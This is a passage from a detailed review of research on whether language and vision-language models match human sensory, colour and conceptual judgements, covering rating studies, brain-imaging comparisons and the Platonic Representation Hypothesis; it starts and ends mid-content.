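| 6 senses | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| 5 body parts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

A model can pass this test without fully capturing what people agree on. Suppose shared opinion and personal noise each account for half the variance in each person's ratings. Two people's ratings then have a correlation of 0.5, but the shared opinion has a correlation of 0.71 with each person's ratings, because it contains no noise. A model could pass by reaching 0.5 with each person, although its correlation with the shared opinion would be only 0.71. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass. The models' failures on most of the senses are especially convincing because small samples make a shortfall harder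 to detect, and Xu and colleagues had only 105 pairs of people to compare for each sense, against 22,730 for each Glasgow dimension.

Representational similarity analysis gave less uniform results. For all four models, agreement with people was highest on the non-sensorimotor dimensions. For the GPT models, it was only slightly lower for the senses but much lower for actions. For the Google models, it was much lower for both, with no reliable difference between them.

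Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results on actions. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or knowledge of actions may depend more on having a body. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, since a model would do badly under either one.

### Whether images explain GPT-4's advantage

GPT-4's ratings matched human ratings much more closely than GPT-3.5's did, especially on dimensions related to sight. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each of the 18 dimensions correlates with vision in human ratings. The correlation is 0.69 for imageability, for example, and 0.01 for taste. These correlations accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and for 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM.

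It is tempting to credit the images, but GPT-4 is also a later and generally more capable model, and OpenAI has not published its size or training data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of images. Several of their own results suggest that something else also improved:

- GPT-4 gained on taste too. In the comparison with individuals, GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement on taste by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05, although photographs don't convey flavours.
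- Gemini had trained on images, but it fell further short on vision (1.79 standard deviations) than text-only GPT-3.5 did (1.44).
- DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4.

A model that learns better from text might also improve most on visual dimensions, because people write so much about how things look. If so, the pattern Xu and colleagues found would appear even without training on images.

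*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on a different task. The researchers described two stimuli in text, such as two colours by their computer codes, and asked the models how similar the stimuli were. Each prompt included three example pairs with human ratings.

| Stimuli | Best model | Correlation with human judgements |
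| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitches | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness levels | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Tastes | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Musical instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

Images do not seem to be the main cause of GPT-4's improvement, because they should have helped most with colour, and GPT-4 gained no more there than on pitch or taste. Its correlation was higher than the average of the two older models by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste. Showing GPT-4 the colours themselves gave a correlation of 0.77, no better than giving it their names (0.79).

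A model can reach some of these high correlations with little knowledge of perception. The loudness levels ran from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, so the difference between two tones' levels gives a good estimate of how similar they sound. For pitch, the models rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as people do, which a simple difference in frequency would not predict. GPT-4 often mentioned octaves when explaining these ratings, so it may have learned this from books about music, which would still mean that text contained the information.

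In Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, GPT-4 rated how strongly each of 70 concepts, from "carrot" to "justice", goes with each of 71 colours. With colours given as codes, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.70 to 0.73 with people's, depending on how the researchers prompted it. With coloured squares, the figure was 0.76, which wasn't reliably better than the best text result. Giving it both raised the correlation to 0.80, but two groups of people reached 0.93. (A smaller experiment with closely matched Qwen-3 models did find an advantage for the version trained on images.)

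GPT-4 matched people better on concepts that people associate with particular colours, whether the concepts were abstract or concrete. It did well on "love", which is abstract but has strong colour associations, and badly on "bird", which is concrete but can be many colours. People also agreed less with one another about concepts without strong colour associations.

GPT-4's associations were good enough to choose chart colours that people could interpret. The researchers used the version that saw both codes and squares to colour bar charts without labels, then asked people to match each bar to a concept. Participants got 81% right. An earlier group got 66% right with colours chosen from human ratings.

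### Ratings from systems trained only on text

Commercial models are hard to use as evidence about training on text alone, because their developers disclose little about the training and the published human ratings might be in the training data. Chen and colleagues avoided both problems by using word vectors computed only from Chinese text. They fitted a formula, similar to a linear probe, that predicts a word's rating on each dimension from its vector, and tested it on words they had not used for fitting.

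The predicted ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with the human ones. The correlation was highest for vision, at 0.78, even though the system had never received an image, and lowest for taste, at 0.39. The low figure for taste is partly an artefact, because more than 80% of the words had taste ratings below 1, and rank correlations depend heavily on how those words are ordered. The formula did predict a strong taste for "breakfast", though it gave a rating of 3.0 and the human rating was 4.5.

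The average correlation of 0.62 is the same as the one Chen and colleagues found between their own norms and an earlier Chinese set of human ratings. This comparison makes the word vectors look somewhat better than they are, because the earlier set contained only nouns and the formula had learned from the same raters whose answers it was predicting. But it shows that a correlation well below 1 need not mean a large gap between a model and people.

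The result shows that the vectors contain the information needed to predict human ratings. It doesn't show that a text-only system would give good ratings without help, because the formula was fitted to human ratings. Distances between the predicted ratings of different words also matched the human distances fairly well, with a correlation of 0.54.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied LLaMA3-70B, a language model trained only to predict text, with no later training on people's ratings of its answers. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded its internal numbers just before it produced the word "moon". When shown 24 examples of the task first, the model produced exactly the intended word 89% of the time.

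The researchers used these numbers to place things on 52 scales, such as animals by speed or clothing by age. The results correlated above 0.5 with human ratings on 48 of the scales. The median correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.95 between two groups of people, and the weakest was for clothing by age. Training on text alone was therefore enough for the model to order most kinds of things much as people do, at least on the scales tested.

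People's concepts also depend on their language, and models reproduce these differences. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the same colour codes in English and in Russian, it made this distinction in Russian, much as Russian speakers do. So did GPT-3.5, which was not trained on images. Because the codes were identical, the difference in where the models drew the boundaries came from human usage. Part of the models' agreement with people about colour is therefore copied from that usage, even if the order of the colours reflects something about human vision.

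### Teaching a model to rate

If a model has learned more than its ratings show, a little extra training should improve those ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The figures below are correlations between the model's distances between words and the human distances. Those distances are based on ratings of all 11 dimensions for English and of the six senses for Dutch.

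| Version of GPT-4o-mini | English words | Dutch words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| Trained on English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Trained on Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

A further version trained on multiple-choice questions about the senses improved only slightly at rating words.

Wu and colleagues present fine-tuning as a way to close the gap left by training on text, without the cost of training on images. But GPT-4o-mini, the model they fine-tuned, could already accept images when OpenAI released it in July 2024, so it must have trained on them. Text-only training therefore can't explain its poor initial ratings, and the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning can replace training on images.

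GPT-4o-mini's initial ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, worse than on any other dimension, although sight was the one sense that its training had included. Chen and colleagues' word vectors, which were based on Chinese word counts, reached 0.78 with a fitted formula. GPT-4o-mini was probably using the scale differently from people, since it is unlikely to contain less information about what people can see than those word counts do. It also rated each word in a separate prompt, whereas Xu and colleagues gave their models lists that opened with five words chosen to help raters calibrate.

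The further training probably revealed much information that was already in the model. None of the test words were in the training set, so memorising ratings would not have been enough. Before training, for example, the model gave the test word "shouter" a fairly flat set of ratings, and afterwards it gave high ratings for hearing and for the mouth. The training taught the model how people use the scale, but to apply that to a new word, the model also needed information about what shouters do. Transfer between languages supports this interpretation. So does the rise in the correlation for actions, from 0.105 to 0.345, after training on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses.

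But some of the improvement probably came from training on the human ratings. The same words can resemble one another in many ways, and a model can learn from thousands of ratings which similarities matter for each sense. Someone who knew a lot about food might still need examples to learn that people rate "breakfast" higher for smell than for touch. Varying the number of examples would be one way to estimate how much the model learned from them. If 50 ratings worked nearly as well as the ratings for 2,358 words, the model must already have contained most of the information. Wu and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

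The failure of the multiple-choice training is weak evidence on this question. That training used only 800 examples, compared with almost 26,000 for the English ratings, and practice at choosing between four answers doesn't teach a model how to use a scale from 0 to 5.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the model's semantic space, because the words it rated best before were not the ones it rated best afterwards. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, since they calculated distances from the model's answers rather than its internal numbers. The answers could change this much even if the model had only learned a new way to report the same knowledge.

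### Rating words and listing what comes to mind

A rating question specifies which dimension to consider. To find out which dimensions people think of unprompted, psychologists ask them to list whatever a word brings to mind. "Art" might suggest a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models two versions of this task, using abstract words such as "justice". A separate model sorted the answers into categories, which in one version were sensorimotor experience, internal states and emotions, social life, and verbal associations. They then checked whether the same words led models and people to the same kinds of answer. They also repeated with models an experiment in which people had rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality.

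| Task | Best model's average correlation with people | Estimated human ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listing four properties (293 words) | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing five properties (236 words) | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating on 14 dimensions (751 words) | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Models listed more verbal associations and fewer emotions and internal states than people did. They mentioned sensorimotor experiences about as often as people, but for different words. Larger models gave more humanlike ratings but not more humanlike lists, and the models' lists resembled one another much more than they resembled people's. The results hardly changed when people sorted three leading models' answers by hand.

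The human ceiling may exaggerate the gap in listing. It is the correlation expected between two groups of people, and averaging over a group removes most individual differences, so a single person's list would match the group average much less well. Still, random variation in the models' answers can't explain the gap, because each model's results were averaged over ten runs and the models' results agreed with one another.

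Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the verbal associations to training models to predict words from other words, and doubt that more text will fix the problem. But the 21 models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which all accept images and showed the same pattern, though images may not help much with "justice". The associations may also come from training the models to be useful assistants, since listing fairness and law may seem a more helpful answer to a question about justice than describing a knot in the stomach. Comparing these models with versions trained only to predict text would help separate the two explanations.

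The researchers found features inside two small Gemma models whose activity, as the model prepared to list properties, correlated with human ratings at about 0.6 to 0.8 on most dimensions. When they strengthened the feature for social life, one model listed about 15% more social properties. So a model can represent how social or emotional a word is without mentioning it as people would.

### What a rating reports

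Someone who rates "flower" for smell is usually describing their own experience. The models' ratings described other people's experience, as did the blind Dutch speakers' ratings of words for vision.

A concept has to guide many judgements, and a rating tests only one of them. Qihui Xu and colleagues argue that a model asked about human beings must still answer from its own internal representations. That is true, but the representation behind a rating may have little influence on the model's other judgements. For example, blind people who know that bananas are yellow give colour less weight than sighted people do when they judge which objects are similar.

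It is also unclear how much people draw on sensory experience when they think about a word's meaning. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Qihui Xu and colleagues' study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask when speakers automatically retrieve this experience and how much of it language already encodes. If people often rely on language alone, a text-only model could lack the experience behind a rating and still use the word much as people do.

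Tasks that don't name a dimension to rate come closer to testing the concept itself. In one used by Ningyu Xu and colleagues, people picked the odd one out from photographs of three objects. LLaMA3-70B's representations, which had closely matched human ratings on most scales, predicted 52% of these choices. Guessing would get 33%, and disagreement among people limits any prediction to about 68%. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. This is partly because the photographs showed the colour of a particular object, while the model had only a general description. But people also notice colour without being asked to, and the model's representations may encode an object's colour without giving it the same weight.

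## Models trained with and without images

Training on images might help a model match people's odd-one-out choices when those choices depend on colour or texture, where LLaMA3-70B fell short. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 can't show whether it does, because the two models differ in much more than training on images. To measure the effect of images, researchers need two models that differ only in whether they were trained on them.

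### What a fair comparison needs

The ideal experiment trains two networks from scratch with the same architecture, text and amount of training, but gives one of them pictures to go with the text. Both then take the same text-only tests, because a model given a picture during the test may get the answer from it.

Both models have to train on the same kind of text, as well as the same amount. Images usually come with captions, which describe visible things. The text-only model therefore has to train on the same captions without the images. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a benefit of the captions for a benefit of the images.

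Few researchers can afford to train a large model twice, so many compare ready-made pairs of models. Developers often build a vision-language model (VLM) by attaching an image-processing network to a finished text-only model and continuing the training. Comparing the VLM with its text-only parent holds the architecture and most of the text constant, but not the amount of training. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists the amount of training data for several such pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens of text and images on top of its parent's 7 trillion, and DeepSeek-VL-7B on about 400 billion on top of 2 trillion. Each VLM had about a fifth more training than its parent, and much of the extra material was text, so a proper control would continue training the parent on that text alone.

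Developers also differ in how much of the parent model they change. Idefics2's developers adapted Mistral-7B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Idefics2 and its parent had a correlation of 0.95 in a representational similarity analysis (RSA) of 148 test sentences, compared with 0.90 for the Qwen2 pair, 0.81 for the DeepSeek pair and 0.57 for two unrelated models. If Idefics2 does no better than Mistral on a test, the reason may be that the adaptation hardly changed how it handles language.

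### Green bananas

Reporting bias arises because people tend to give as much information as the listener needs and no more, as the philosopher H. P. Grice observed. People assume that a banana is yellow, so they are more likely to mention its colour when it is green. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" appears 332% more often than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, so a learner that inferred a banana's usual colour from these counts alone would get it wrong.

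Paik and colleagues asked people how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours. They had 14 text-only models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are", and compared the models' colour predictions with people's answers and with counts of colour words in books.

| Objects | Mentions with a colour word in front | Models' agreement with people | Models' agreement with word counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
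| One typical colour (carrot) | 5.6% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| A few typical colours (apple) | 9.7% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Any colour (car) | 20.3% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Writers clearly leave out the colours of carrots more often than those of cars, and the models' predictions matched the books more closely than they matched people. This reporting bias may not be the main reason the models agreed poorly with people, though. It should lower agreement most for objects with one typical colour, but agreement on those was only 0.03 lower than on objects that can be any colour, which is small given how much the scores varied from object to object.

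The text-only models also contained more information about colour than their completions showed. Paik and colleagues trained a small network on 311 objects to predict an object's colours from a model's representations, then tested it on other objects. Agreement with people was 0.54 for the best GPT-2 model, 0.55 for the best RoBERTa model and 0.64 for CLIP, which had learned to match photographs with captions. Training on images therefore seemed to reduce the problem without removing it, although CLIP had also trained on different text.

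Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Is BERT Blind?*, found a larger advantage for CLIP. They used only the part of CLIP that processes text. Because CLIP wasn't trained to fill in blanks, they put each possible answer into a sentence and chose the one that changed the sentence's representation least, on the theory that an odd word changes it more than an expected one. They tested SBERT, a text-only model, in the same way, but had BERT fill in the blanks directly, as it was trained to do.

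| Test | BERT-large (text) | SBERT (text) | CLIP (text and images) | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colours of about 50 familiar things | 49% | 20% | 84% | 11% |
| Colours of 15 fruits and vegetables | 47% | 7% | 80% | 11% |
| Shapes of 109 things | 59% | 51% | 80% | 33% |
| Missing verb in a sentence | 91% | 24% | 13% | 10% |

Alper and colleagues conclude that training on images helps with visual knowledge, while models such as CLIP do worse on language that has nothing to do with sight. The comparison with SBERT supports the first half of this, because the two models took the test in the same way and CLIP did far better. It weakens the second half. SBERT did poorly on verbs too, so some of CLIP's failure there probably comes from the method. (Each score is also the best of many wordings of the question, which flatters every model on lists this short.)

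Captions might have helped CLIP by stating obvious colours more often than books do. Alper and colleagues checked this in the captions used to train OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP that did even better on colours. They found that these captions also show reporting bias, the tendency to leave out what is obvious, and concluded that caption wording can't be the main reason for the improvement. The pictures are therefore the most likely source, though the models also differed in size, training method and amount of text.

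All of these models are several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what a text-only model can learn today. DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, rated words about as well as GPT-4 did. But training on images may still help with colour. In Mukherjee and colleagues' 2026 study of colour associations, the version of Qwen-3 trained on images did better than a closely matched version trained without them.

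### Word learning from captions

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, came much closer to the ideal experiment. They trained small networks from scratch on sets of 4,300 to 2.1 million captioned pictures, or 64,000 to 32 million words. The text-only networks got the same captions without the pictures.

The other networks learned from pictures in several ways. Networks based on CLIP learned to give each caption a representation that matched its own picture better than other pictures. Networks based on a model called GIT predicted each word of the caption from the picture and the preceding words. Zhuang and colleagues also trained versions that received the words of each caption separately, with every word used as a label for the picture. These versions could not learn from co-occurrence statistics because they never received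 two words together.

With little data, the CLIP design with single-word labels learned faster than the text-only networks on two of the tests. One compared the network's scores for how related two words are with people's ratings. The other used a linear probe to predict features that people list for a word, such as "edible" for "apple". The CLIP networks did worse than the text-only ones on grammar and on relations such as opposites. By 32 million words, the text-only networks had caught up or moved ahead on every test. Frank estimates that a child in a talkative home hears a million words a month, which adds up to 32 million in under three years.

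Training on pictures and whole captions together did not give the best results. The CLIP design did significantly worse with whole captions than with single words. The GIT design did about as well as the text-only networks, and its results on which words are related were almost identical to theirs, so it had evidently learned word meanings mostly from the text. A third design, based on Flamingo, mostly did no better than text alone.

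Training with images changed what the networks learned, even where the overall scores were similar. With single-word labels, the CLIP design matched people better on concrete words than on abstract ones, while the text-only networks did equally well on both. CLIP did worse on verbs, presumably because a still photograph contains little information about actions. Adding images also made the learned relations between colour words less like people's. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that people treat "red" and "blue" as two members of one category, while the network relied too much on how different the colours look.

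This experiment may understate what pictures add to ordinary text. Its text-only networks learned only from captions, so every sentence described a visible scene. A network trained on the same number of words from legal opinions and football reports would have had more to gain from pictures.

*Language with Vision* (2022) combined text and images in a different way, first computing word vectors from two small bodies of text and then adjusting them with a model trained to link words and images. The adjustment significantly improved the vectors' match with human judgements of word similarity. Text and images did not have to compete during training, which may be why this method succeeded where the GIT and CLIP designs failed.

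### Whether more text makes up for missing pictures

More text reduces random error but doesn't remove bias. If writers mention green bananas four times as often as yellow ones, ten million mentions give a more accurate estimate of that ratio than ten do, but green bananas are still mentioned more often. A learner has to get the right answer from different sentences, such as one explaining that bananas turn yellow as they ripen. A larger body of text contains more such sentences, and a more capable model makes better use of them.

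The benefit of images should shrink at different rates for different kinds of knowledge. Earlier results fit this prediction. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, images no longer helped models judge which words were related once the models had trained on 32 million words. BERT had trained on about 3.3 billion words, a hundred times as many, and still did much worse than CLIP on the colours of familiar things. We can't calculate the rates from these two studies because they used different models and different text, but models seem to learn from text that bananas are related to apples long before they reliably learn what colour bananas are.

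Images also seem to help more with fine distinctions than with broad ones. *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind* added visual and emotional features to simple models of word meaning, and the models then predicted people's judgements better. The improvement was especially large for everyday concepts in the same category, such as different kinds of fruit. It was also larger for models built from ordinary text than for models built from word associations, which are the words people say first when given another word. These associations evidently contain some of the sensory and emotional information that people's writing leaves out.

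### Concepts in the brain scanner

Comparing models with brain recordings doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which indicate roughly where the brain is active. Researchers either use RSA to compare the brain's responses to different words with a model's representations, or fit a formula that predicts the responses from the representations and test it on new material.

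Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, compared two text-only models with versions trained on captioned pictures: BERT with VisualBERT, and SimCSE with MCSE. They tested the models against brain recordings of 36 people reading 320 nouns, half for objects and half for events, and against human ratings of the same nouns on 48 aspects of experience, such as colour, hand movements and unpleasantness. In both pairs, the text-only model correlated more strongly with both the ratings and the recordings. SimCSE's correlation with the ratings was 0.52, and MCSE's was 0.45. BERT's correlation with the brain recordings was 0.23, and VisualBERT's was about half that. The human ratings' correlation with the recordings was only 0.27. Once the researchers removed what BERT could explain, VisualBERT explained nothing further.

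They checked whether caption style was responsible. The models had processed each noun in a plain sentence such as "Someone mentioned the submarine", which might have put those trained on captions at a disadvantage. When the nouns appeared in caption-like sentences instead, every model's correlation with the brain rose, but the text-only models stayed ahead. The gap was smaller for objects, where BERT and VisualBERT did not reliably differ, than for events such as social occasions. This suggests that training on captions made the models worse at less concrete words. Bavaresco and Fernández similarly propose that captions shift a model's representations towards concrete meanings, which would make the poor results a side effect of the captions.

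*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024), an earlier study that Bavaresco also led, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that models trained on images tended to match brain responses better than their text-only counterparts, even when the test included no pictures. VisualBERT was among the best of the models trained on images. Participants in this study thought about each word's meaning alongside a sentence or a picture, whereas those in the later study read single nouns and rated how often they encountered the thing named. A sentence or picture may be more likely than a bare noun to make people imagine a scene, in which case the two studies recorded people in rather different mental states.

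Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, analysed the same recordings as the 2024 study, from 17 people and 180 concepts, with 15 mostly newer models. When the input was text, LLaVA matched the brain about as well as Vicuna, the text-only model it was built from, and the Qwen2.5 models trained with and without images also did about equally well. The 2024 study likewise found no difference between Idefics2 and Mistral when the context was a sentence. In these recordings, the advantage of training on images therefore appears mainly in older designs such as VisualBERT, which process text and pictures together in one small network.

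Ryskina and colleagues' main result bears more directly on concepts. Language models, including those trained only on text, better predicted a brain region's responses to sentences when that region responded to concepts consistently across formats. Each concept had appeared as a word in a sentence, as a word surrounded by related words, and as a labelled picture. For every small region of the brain, they calculated how similar its pattern of responses to the 180 concepts was from one format to another. A region that responded strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats would score highly. Across 360 brain areas, this score had a correlation of 0.79 with how well the models predicted responses to sentences. The relationship also held in a region near the visual areas that showed no particular preference for language.

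Giving the multimodal models the pictures as well as the text improved the match, especially in that region near the visual areas. But the models were then processing the same pictures that the participants had seen, so the improvement isn't evidence of better concepts. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) examined why models that process both video and sound match brain activity better than models limited to one kind of input. Features of the video and sound themselves explained only part of the advantage, so combining them seems to contribute something too.

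### Reading whole sentences

Wu and colleagues made the most careful comparison of recent model pairs. They used recordings of about 50 adults reading 148 sentences from science and technology articles in a brain scanner that also tracked their eyes. Readers often jump back to an earlier word, usually to resolve an ambiguity or connect two parts of a sentence. Language models have a rough counterpart in attention weights, which determine how much the processing of each word draws on each earlier word. The researchers fitted formulas to predict the backward jumps and the accompanying brain activity from these weights, then tested the formulas on an article left out of the fitting.

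The table shows whether the model trained on images predicted backward eye movements better than its parent, and how much its correlation with brain activity differed from its parent's. The last two columns cover the 20% of sentences with the least visual vocabulary and the 20% with the most, according to the Lancaster norms.

| Pair | Better on eye movements? | Brain, all sentences | Brain, least visual | Brain, most visual |
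| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL | yes (p = 0.007) | −0.0006 | −0.0014 | +0.0030 |
| DeepSeek and DeepSeek-VL | yes (p = 0.002) | +0.0005 | −0.0025 | +0.0022 |
| Mistral and Idefics2 | no (p = 0.17) | +0.0014 | +0.0015 | +0.0014 |

Across the whole cortex, the two models in each pair were equivalent within the researchers' chosen margin of 0.01, and also within 0.005. In the first two pairs, the models trained on images tended to do slightly better on visual sentences and slightly worse on the rest, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the averages. Idefics2, which had stayed closest to its parent, showed no such pattern.

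These effects are small. Differences in how visual the sentences were explained 2.0% of the sentence-to-sentence variation in the difference between the two Qwen2 models, and 2.8% for the DeepSeek pair. When the analysis was repeated with the models' representations instead of attention weights, the improvement on eye movements was about 0.002 in R² for Qwen2 and 0.003 for DeepSeek. A smaller Qwen2 pair also showed the eye-movement improvement but no reliable effect of visual vocabulary.

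The extra text could explain the gain on eye movements, since these models had trained for longer. It is less obvious why extra text would help only with visual sentences, unless it was mostly captions and other descriptions of pictures. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these causes.

### What a finding of no difference can mean

Several of these comparisons found that images made little or no difference. The simplest explanation is that text already contains whatever the test measures. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this from a study of people. Its 63 participants arranged 100 photographs on a screen so that similar scenes were close together, and in another session did the same with one-sentence captions. The two average arrangements correlated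 at 0.78. Both also predicted the brain responses of eight other people who had looked at the photographs, with peak correlations of 0.36 for the photograph arrangement and 0.35 for the caption arrangement. The caption arrangement predicted these responses even when the people making it had not yet seen the photographs.

A short sentence can therefore preserve most of what people agree on when they compare scenes. But the participants could see, and they may have imagined each scene as they read. The choice of photographs also favoured agreement, because a procedure picked the 100 scenes whose captions differed most in meaning. A short caption might not distinguish two kitchens as well as it distinguishes a kitchen from a ski slope. The figure of 0.78 is also for averages over the whole group, whereas the correlation between one person's arrangement of photographs and another's arrangement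 of captions was only 0.16.

A second explanation is that the pictures contain useful information but the model doesn't learn to use it. If the preceding words already predict the next word well, a picture can barely reduce the model's error, so the model learns little from it. Zhuang and colleagues' results are hard to explain any other way, because pictures helped when each came with a single word and stopped helping when they came with the whole caption.

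Xie and Alanwar found the same problem in larger systems. They gave six vision-language models images and text that disagreed, and varied how reliable each was. The models shifted towards the more reliable source, but only 11 to 82% as far as an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text. Xie and Alanwar also trained a robot controller on scenes in which a visual marker always indicated the task. The controller never learned to use the marker, because the written instruction was already enough to identify the task. If multimodal models often learn this way, they resemble text-only models because they rely on the text, not because images have nothing to add.

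The images may also have improved the model's concepts, and the test was not sensitive enough to detect it. This is a serious worry for tests that use brain recordings. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies, one of which found that models trained on 100 million words already match brain responses nearly as well as models trained on billions. A measure that barely changes with so much more language training could easily miss the effect of images. Another of the studies found that models that represent text with longer lists of numbers can score better for that reason alone, even without training. Ryskina and colleagues say that their prediction method, which picks the best layer and settings for each model, obscures differences between models.

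Tests of knowledge that writers leave out are more sensitive, and images have made the clearest difference on those that cover the colours and shapes of familiar things. But a photograph provides only part of what a sighted person gets from the world. It doesn't show how a banana changes from green to brown over two weeks, or how a soft one feels when pressed.

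## Whether text models and vision models arrange things alike

A text-only model that agrees with people may have copied the way they use words. A vision model trained only on photographs can't do that, so if it arranges things much as a text-only model does, the resemblance must come from something photographs and writing share, whether that is the world itself or people's choices about what to record. Most research on this question starts from one hypothesis, and two papers from 2026 re-examined the evidence for it.

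### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and better models are supposed to recover more of the reality that produced them.

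Huh and colleagues expect convergence to increase with scale because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one photograph and one sentence. The learners in the proof learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random.

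1. Suppose snow and skis occur close together eight times as often as chance would predict.
2. Each event has one photograph, so the photographs of snow and skis also occur together eight times as often as chance. The same is true of the sentences.
3. The best such learner gives two observations a similarity equal to the logarithm of this ratio plus a constant. For snow and skis, the logarithm is about 2.1.
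4. The vision learner and the text learner therefore end up with the same table of similarities (apart from the constant), although neither has received the other's data.

This is nearly the same score that arranged the word vectors for the months in a ring, now applied to photographs as well.

Real photographs and sentences don't match one to one, and they contain different information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to see a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that agreement between text models and vision models is limited by how much information the two kinds of data share and by the models' capacity. They leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

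Sharing information may not be enough for models to converge, either. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses simplified networks that can converge perfectly, even though most solutions with the lowest possible error don't share a representation, so something in training must favour the ones that do.

### Two measures of agreement

To compute mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, experimenters take *n* captioned photographs and give the photographs to the vision model and the captions to the text model. For each item, they list the *k* items nearest to it in each model and work out what fraction of the two lists match. The score is the average of these fractions. In this made-up case, *n* is 6 and *k* is 2:

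| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the text model | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lemon | lime, tennis ball | lime, banana | 0.5 |
| lime | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, banana | 0.5 |
| banana | lemon, lime | lemon, lime | 1 |
| tennis ball | lemon, lime | racket, shuttlecock | 0 |
| racket | shuttlecock, tennis ball | shuttlecock, tennis ball | 1 |
| shuttlecock | racket, tennis ball | racket, tennis ball | 1 |

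The average is 0.67. Two unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.4 here.

Like representational similarity analysis (RSA), centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities between all pairs of items. The experimenter adjusts each model's table of similarities so that zero means average, multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. Dividing the sum by a measure of the tables' overall size gives a score between 0 and 1. Large entries affect the score most, so CKA mainly reflects a model's broadest divisions, such as animals versus vehicles.

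Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and set *k* to 10, so chance would give about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues don't know whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. They first tried CKA and found only a weak trend. They preferred nearest neighbours partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is a reasonable argument, but the result still depends on the choice of measure.

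### Correcting for the size of the networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike. Wider networks can score higher because CKA scores show some similarity even between random tables when there are many numbers per item and few items. Some language models represent each item with 8,192 numbers, eight times the number of items in the test. Deeper networks can also score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and having more pairs makes a high score by chance more likely.

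Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After 200 shuffles they find the score τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

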